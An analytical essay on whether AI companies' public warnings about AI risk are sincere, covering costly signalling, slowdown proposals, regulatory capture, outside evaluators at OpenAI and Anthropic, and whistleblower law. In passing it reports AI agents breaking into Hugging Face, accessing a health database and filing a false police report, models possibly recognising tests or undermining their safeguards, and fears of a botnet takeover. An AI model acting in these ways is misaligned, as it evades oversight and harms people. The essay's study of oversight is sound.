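When people have reason to lie, they can sometimes prove their sincerity by taking on a burden. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) trace this idea to the economist Michael Spence, who used it in 1973 to explain why people study for degrees in subjects they will never use, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who applied it to animals. For example, a peacock has an enormous tail that a weak bird could not carry.

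An expensive action is credible only if it would leave an impostor worse off. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe two ways this can happen. The action can be a greater burden for the impostor, as a mathematics degree is for someone who finds mathematics hard, or it can burden everyone equally but benefit the impostor less.

Founding a safety team is weak evidence that a company is sincere about AI risk. Sincere and insincere companies pay the same salaries, and both get good publicity and an easier time recruiting. A sincere company also values the team's research, but a small team costs so little that the publicity alone makes it worthwhile for an insincere one.

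Some invented numbers show how much an observer should learn from it. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% belief that a company is serious about safety, and thinks that 90% of serious companies would found a team, compared with 70% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, the company's founding of a team should raise that belief to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

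Later the company closes the team. The observer thinks that 20% of serious companies would do this at some point, compared with 50% of the others. The belief falls to

(0.56 × 0.2) ÷ (0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.5) ≈ 34%.

With these numbers, an observer learns more from a team's closure than from its founding, because serious and insincere companies differ more in how often they close teams than in how often they found them. The observer's estimate of the chance that a company is serious would be lower still, at 25%, if it had never founded a team. But if serious and insincere companies close teams equally often, the estimate stays at 56% after a closure.

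When a company says that it has "integrated" its safety team, it is claiming that companies serious about safety reorganise as often as any others. People who argue about the announcement are arguing about that claim. Closures are too few, and too different from one another, to show how often each kind of company reorganises, so reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same closure.

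Employees can send costly signals too, as OpenAI's critics did when its exit terms put their equity at risk.

### Altman's charge and Amodei's call for a slowdown

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known accusation of marketing through fear. Soon after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis". Axios reported that Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said such gloom hadn't helped. Neowin reported that he made the accusation on the *Core Memory* podcast and was referring to Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

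Anthropic's restricted launch did make Mythos both famous and exclusive, which is good marketing. But Altman, who criticised the restriction, runs Anthropic's main competitor and had often warned about AI himself. That April, after someone attacked his home with a firebomb, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported. In September, OpenAI placed a similar restriction on the strongest hacking abilities of its own model, Astra. If restricting a dangerous model is reasonable when OpenAI does it, restricting Mythos can't by itself show that Anthropic was exaggerating.

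Amodei published his first call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

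He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei said some kinds of agreement were legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of checking whether they complied.

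He also said he had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. He compared such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought another year or two with current models could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

The four biggest AI laboratories rarely agree, yet they all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But endorsing a coordinated slowdown commits a company to very little, since no company has to do anything until the others do. Amodei himself presented the slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and only his first step required Anthropic to act alone.

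Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, an objection that applies even if Amodei was sincere. He asked who should set the pace, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

*'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter of 5 October in which Senator Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's share offering. Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. He complained that such remarks left out how AI could defend Americans against those threats.

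The tension Moreno found is real, but it isn't a contradiction. A person can believe both that a company will probably make a fortune and that its technology has a 25% chance of ending badly, and Amodei argues that careful companies can lower that chance. Moreno assumed that the warnings worked against a share offering, whereas people who call them marketing assume that they help it. Both could be partly right if the warnings impress professional investors but frighten the public.

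### The November proposals and regulatory capture

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlined a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that, around the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on a single day.

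Amodei still opposed a halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some basis. Much of the cost of audits and risk assessments doesn't depend on a company's size, so it would take a larger share of a small firm's budget. A leading company also benefits from any rule that makes it harder for rivals to overtake it.

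Other parts of the plan support the charge less. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A large company that wanted convenient rules would more likely ask for one national standard that overrode state laws. The waiting period would also burden companies that already use AI to speed up their research the most, and Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it had met its own threshold for such acceleration.

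The text of a bill would be better evidence than anyone's motives. A bill will do less to protect the leading companies if it exempts developers below a certain size and lets a public body choose the auditors. It would also help to see whether those companies keep supporting the bill after Congress adds something that hurts them, such as legal liability for damage.

Moreno thought Amodei was spreading panic, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought he was too reassuring. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei always begins with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The two critics were responding to different statements, but their disagreement resembles that of the two confident listeners in the cheap-talk model, who start with opposite beliefs about which way a company leans.

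### What the warnings cost

If executives warn about AI mainly to promote it, they should warn less once the warnings hurt their companies more than they help. By late 2026, the harm was considerable.

On 12 November, four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the nonprofits relied on cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own acknowledgements that AI might someday destroy humanity.

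The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face break-in, which it says OpenAI did not discover until days later. It then lists other incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control. One agent gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December.

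The timing of Amodei's second essay is hard to explain as pure salesmanship. He published it 18 days after the nonprofits sued. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised a defendant not to write publicly about how AI could go wrong while its opponents were collecting such statements. By then he also had Moreno's letter and new shareholders to consider.

The lawsuit is weaker evidence than it first appears. Meta is also a defendant, although its chief executive is not known for warning of extinction, so silence might not have kept Anthropic out of court. Anthropic may also think the case is unlikely to succeed. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, so stopping in November would have looked like an admission that he never meant it. The founders' voting control also makes him harder to remove than most chief executives.

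Anthropic's decision to delay training is better evidence of how seriously it takes AI risk than the statements of its CEO, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier", before using it for research on making future models more capable.

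A delay like this could be a costly signal of the second kind that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe. A sincere company and an insincere one would lose about the same amount of time, but the insincere one would gain only publicity because it places no value on the extra safety. The signal works only if the publicity is worth less than six weeks of progress, which seems likely for a company of Anthropic's size.

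Two things weaken this evidence. First, outsiders don't know when Anthropic meant to start training, and companies often run late for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of chips, so someone with access to the company's internal plans would have to confirm the delay before it counted for much. Second, the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. That is consistent with his view that one company can't slow down much alone, but it also means Anthropic has so far accepted only a small part of the delay he proposes for the industry.

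These costs count against the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. They don't rule out a weaker version of the marketing account, in which executives sincerely believe in the danger but choose when and how to talk about it with the company's interests in mind, as most people in any business do. Neither account settles how large the danger is, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of Amodei's motives for describing it.

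### The words OpenAI uses

Most of this dispute concerns a few prominent statements. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (January 2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo examined nearly everything OpenAI published on its website. They collected 424 articles from December 2015 to July 2025, counted terms belonging to 75 concepts, and looked for clusters of related phrases. They also read the articles and papers that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

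| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

In 2024 OpenAI used "safe" and related words about 98 times as often as "ethics". Only 16 of the 424 OpenAI articles contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used "ethics" most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in the company's research papers, appearing in 31 of 180, so OpenAI wrote somewhat differently for academics than for the public.

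Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and risk, which favours technical specialists over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They call this ethics washing. The wording may well affect which harms get attention, since "safety" at OpenAI often refers to catastrophic misuse, while "ethics" is the usual word for bias and unfair treatment.

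OpenAI hardly ever used the word "ethics", though, so the counts don't show the company abandoning it. Mentions stood at zero every year from 2015 to 2018 and peaked at seven in 2024. The counts are also raw totals, so part of the rise in "safety" could come from OpenAI publishing more. The count for "policy" can mislead too. It surged to 143 in 2017 mainly because the word is a technical term in reinforcement learning for the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

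The study can't show whether OpenAI exaggerated danger or played it down, because "our model is safe" and "our model is not safe" add equally to its word counts. It covers one company, and Wilfley and colleagues leave comparing that company's words with its actions to later research. Word counts alone can't establish ethics washing, which is a gap between what a company says and what it does.

### Whether the market rewards safety

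Another way to judge what a company says about AI risk is to ask what it would do about safety if it cared only about profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) answers this with a mathematical model of one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose customers talk to a chatbot, which saves money but sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

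The companies in the model act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy works backwards from the last step, assuming that everyone maximises profit and foresees how the others will respond. He finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates recover only part of the money its safety work saves the agencies.

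The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges by subscription, recovers half of the benefit, and must spend four times as much to double the benefit. If the agencies are also paying for some safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will spend only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by pooling money to pay for more, but they have no way to do so when they bargain separately.

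In the model, a legal minimum for safety, fines for accidents and subsidies for safety training all increase spending. If the minimum is too strict, businesses may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy did not test the model against data, and he lists several limits. The model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic language or bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. It assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that AI doesn't let one business drive the others out of the market. In the main version, the provider has no legal liability and suffers no damage to its reputation when a chatbot fails. Tsoy finds similar results when he makes the provider liable.

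The main model also has only one provider, so it can't test Joe Benton's claim, made when he left Anthropic, that competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes them neglect safety. It can't test the charge of regulatory capture either, because there is no rival for a rule to burden. Forcing the provider to spend more than it would choose always reduces its profit, so it has a reason to oppose strict rules and, by extension, to play down the risks that might justify them. Anthropic asked for stricter rules, so its motives must include something Tsoy left out, perhaps a wish to hold back competitors or a real fear of catastrophe.

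## Outside evaluators and legal protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders who can't tell why a company is warning or reassuring them need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's motives. A safety team can produce such evidence, but the company can dismiss its members and decide what they publish. An outside evaluator works for someone else and, under a good agreement, has a right to publish. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, but it could not dismiss the METR staff he had been talking to.

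OpenAI has supported independent pre-release tests of its models since GPT-4, well before the break-in. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early versions of its o3 model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so a test of the final version would have come too late to catch it.

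An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Four properties affect how far the public can rely on one:

- **Access:** which models, records and people the evaluator can examine.
- **Independence of funding:** whether the evaluator would lose income by displeasing the company.
- **Control over publication:** who decides what the public may read.
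- **Consequences:** what the company must do after a bad finding.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

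Funding is a bigger problem for one of those other evaluators. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that money from a shared industry fund or a government would be better, but said neither source existed yet.

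OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, or those of their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
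- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access.

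Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with him about access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI approves each person on the team and decides on every request to see more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

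Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing and office costs. METR similarly accepted no money from Anthropic for an assessment it finished in October, but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

OpenAI has more control than Anthropic over what its assessors publish. It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. An unreleased prototype caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, and under these terms Transluce could not have published a finding of similar danger.

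Apollo Research may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They let readers know that information is missing, but not what it is.

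No evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic can stop a launch. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to that regulator is its board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and can delay a release. Anthropic's evaluators depend mainly on publicity, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to block a release.

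### What METR found at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports before it received employee-like access. Its reviews are the best test so far of whether an evaluator will criticise the company that invited it.

The first example is from May 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. It objected to the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion too. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating an important field, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

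The October review covered the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case into eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Other claims concern safeguards that would limit the harm from a misaligned model.

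In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe without anyone stopping it. The risk then cannot be above 2%, even if the model is certainly misaligned. If the next model has a 60% chance of being capable enough, the company can no longer rely on the 2% limit and has to rely on its evidence about alignment and safeguards. METR found that evidence inadequate, so its agreement in October provides little evidence about the risk from later, stronger models.

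The review also shows the value of access. METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR based the review only on what Anthropic had written and did not inspect the monitoring itself.

Anthropic still had the right to veto this review, because METR had agreed to do it before the new terms took effect. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Allowing a critical review that it could have blocked counts in Anthropic's favour. But a veto could still bias the published record, because outsiders might never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

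In November METR published a much closer study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

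METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

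The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. But 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the public wording implied that the company had not crossed it, when it might already have done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

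Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing its own forecast. METR's findings may therefore not have prompted the announcement, but they would have made it awkward for Anthropic to keep saying the threshold had not been met.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to take much of METR's case on trust. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss.

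### Where the law protects whistleblowers

Evaluators see what a company shows them, and employees often know what it hasn't shown. Four kinds of protection were in force or under discussion in December 2026:

| | People protected | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, and legal fees if the employee wins |
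| EU AI Act | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the act | The employer, national authorities or the European AI Office; the public in limited cases | A ban on retaliation, and compensation under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could allow theft of the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a manager | A complaint to the Labor Department, then federal court; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
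| Companies' own policies | Usually current staff; some promises also cover former staff | Safety concerns and breaches of company policy | Managers or a hotline; sometimes the public, without confidential details | Whatever the company decides, unless a court enforces the promise as a contract |

California's law took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

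SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief directors on the reports at least once a quarter. Warren and Trahan had asked OpenAI in 2024 how many hotline reports reached its board.

SB 53's narrow definition of an employee leaves out many people who might have something to report. Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, so the law would probably not have covered him. Korbak's safety work would probably have qualified, but the law does not list outside evaluators among those to whom employees may safely report. A researcher who tells METR about a danger therefore has less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if METR is better able to understand the problem.

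OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research makes such conversations harder still. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so the employee can't report a manager's mistake to them in confidence.

The European rules protect a much wider group of people. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But most frontier research takes place in the United States, and an engineer dismissed there may get little help from a European court.

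Republican senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Without it, American staff must rely on state laws and on federal laws written for other purposes. One of these, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which could include lying to investors about safety. It became more useful in November, when Anthropic's shares began trading.

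### Risks that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report conduct that is already illegal. An employee who reports that a factory is dumping poison can point to a rule against it. No American law required OpenAI to give its Superalignment team the 20% of its computing power that it had promised, so anyone who reported the shortage to a regulator could not have pointed to a violation.

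SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who believes the company has broken its own framework can now report it as a breach of the law. For example, someone at OpenAI who thought the company had ignored its promise to halt development of a Critical model could have reported it to the attorney general.

Each company writes its own framework, which is a weakness because staff have fewer possible breaches to report when their company promises less. After Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, continuing to train without the old safeguards could no longer breach its framework.

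The EU act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so it depends less on what each company promises. Staff can therefore report poor risk management as a breach in itself.

The federal bill would go further by protecting reports of a failure to deal with a serious and "specific" danger, even where no law applies. The protection's reach would depend largely on how courts interpreted "specific". An employee who knew that OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after the alert of June 2026 could have named the test, the danger and the decision, but one who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade might struggle to be specific enough. SB 53 has a similar requirement.

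Companies' own policies can cover risks that break no law, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises about nondisparagement do not let employees disclose confidential evidence. In 2024, the signatories of the "right to warn" letter asked for a channel to regulators and to an independent body with suitable expertise. California has since given some staff a channel to regulators, but nobody has provided one to such an independent body.

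### Consent, leaks and a small community

The writer SE Gyges argues that embedded evaluators have no real authority because the company can withdraw their access at any time. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers "No" and adds that METR has too few staff for the task.

Gyges is right about authority, but METR's reviews show that an evaluator who depends on a company's consent can still publish findings the company dislikes. A company that ended an agreement straight afterwards would have to explain why, and its withdrawal would be especially conspicuous if its rivals continued to take part. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But a company would attract much less notice if it reduced access gradually, by declining requests or approving fewer employees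 for interviews. Only a law requiring access would remove the evaluator's dependence on consent, and Amodei has proposed one.

Companies reasonably worry about leaks, because evaluators handle details that could help hackers or competitors, and METR now works inside two companies that compete directly. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to read internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

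The new arrangements reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site with the company's equipment, so that sensitive files do not have to leave the building. Evaluators can still remember what they have read, but so can employees who move to a rival, as many have.

The most difficult objection is that evaluators can have personal ties to the companies they evaluate, which funding rules don't cover. METR says some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and the group works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR, since an accountant may not normally audit someone they have lived with or dated.

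Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another. A wholly separate group such as Accenture's would have fewer of these personal ties but has a larger commercial interest. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists with no connection to the companies can judge the evaluators too. It would then be harder for a company to hire friendly evaluators.

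Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" that a company is safe, because there is no established way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks evaluators should generate evidence instead of checking vague claims. Publication therefore matters more, since outside scientists need to see how an evaluator reached a judgement that no standard test supports.

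Her remedy works only as far as companies allow. According to Cotra, readers of METR's investigation at OpenAI could largely form their own view, but Anthropic's redactions in November prevented this. A second evaluator from outside METR's circle could examine the redacted material under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. That would test METR's judgement without revealing Anthropic's research methods to its competitors.
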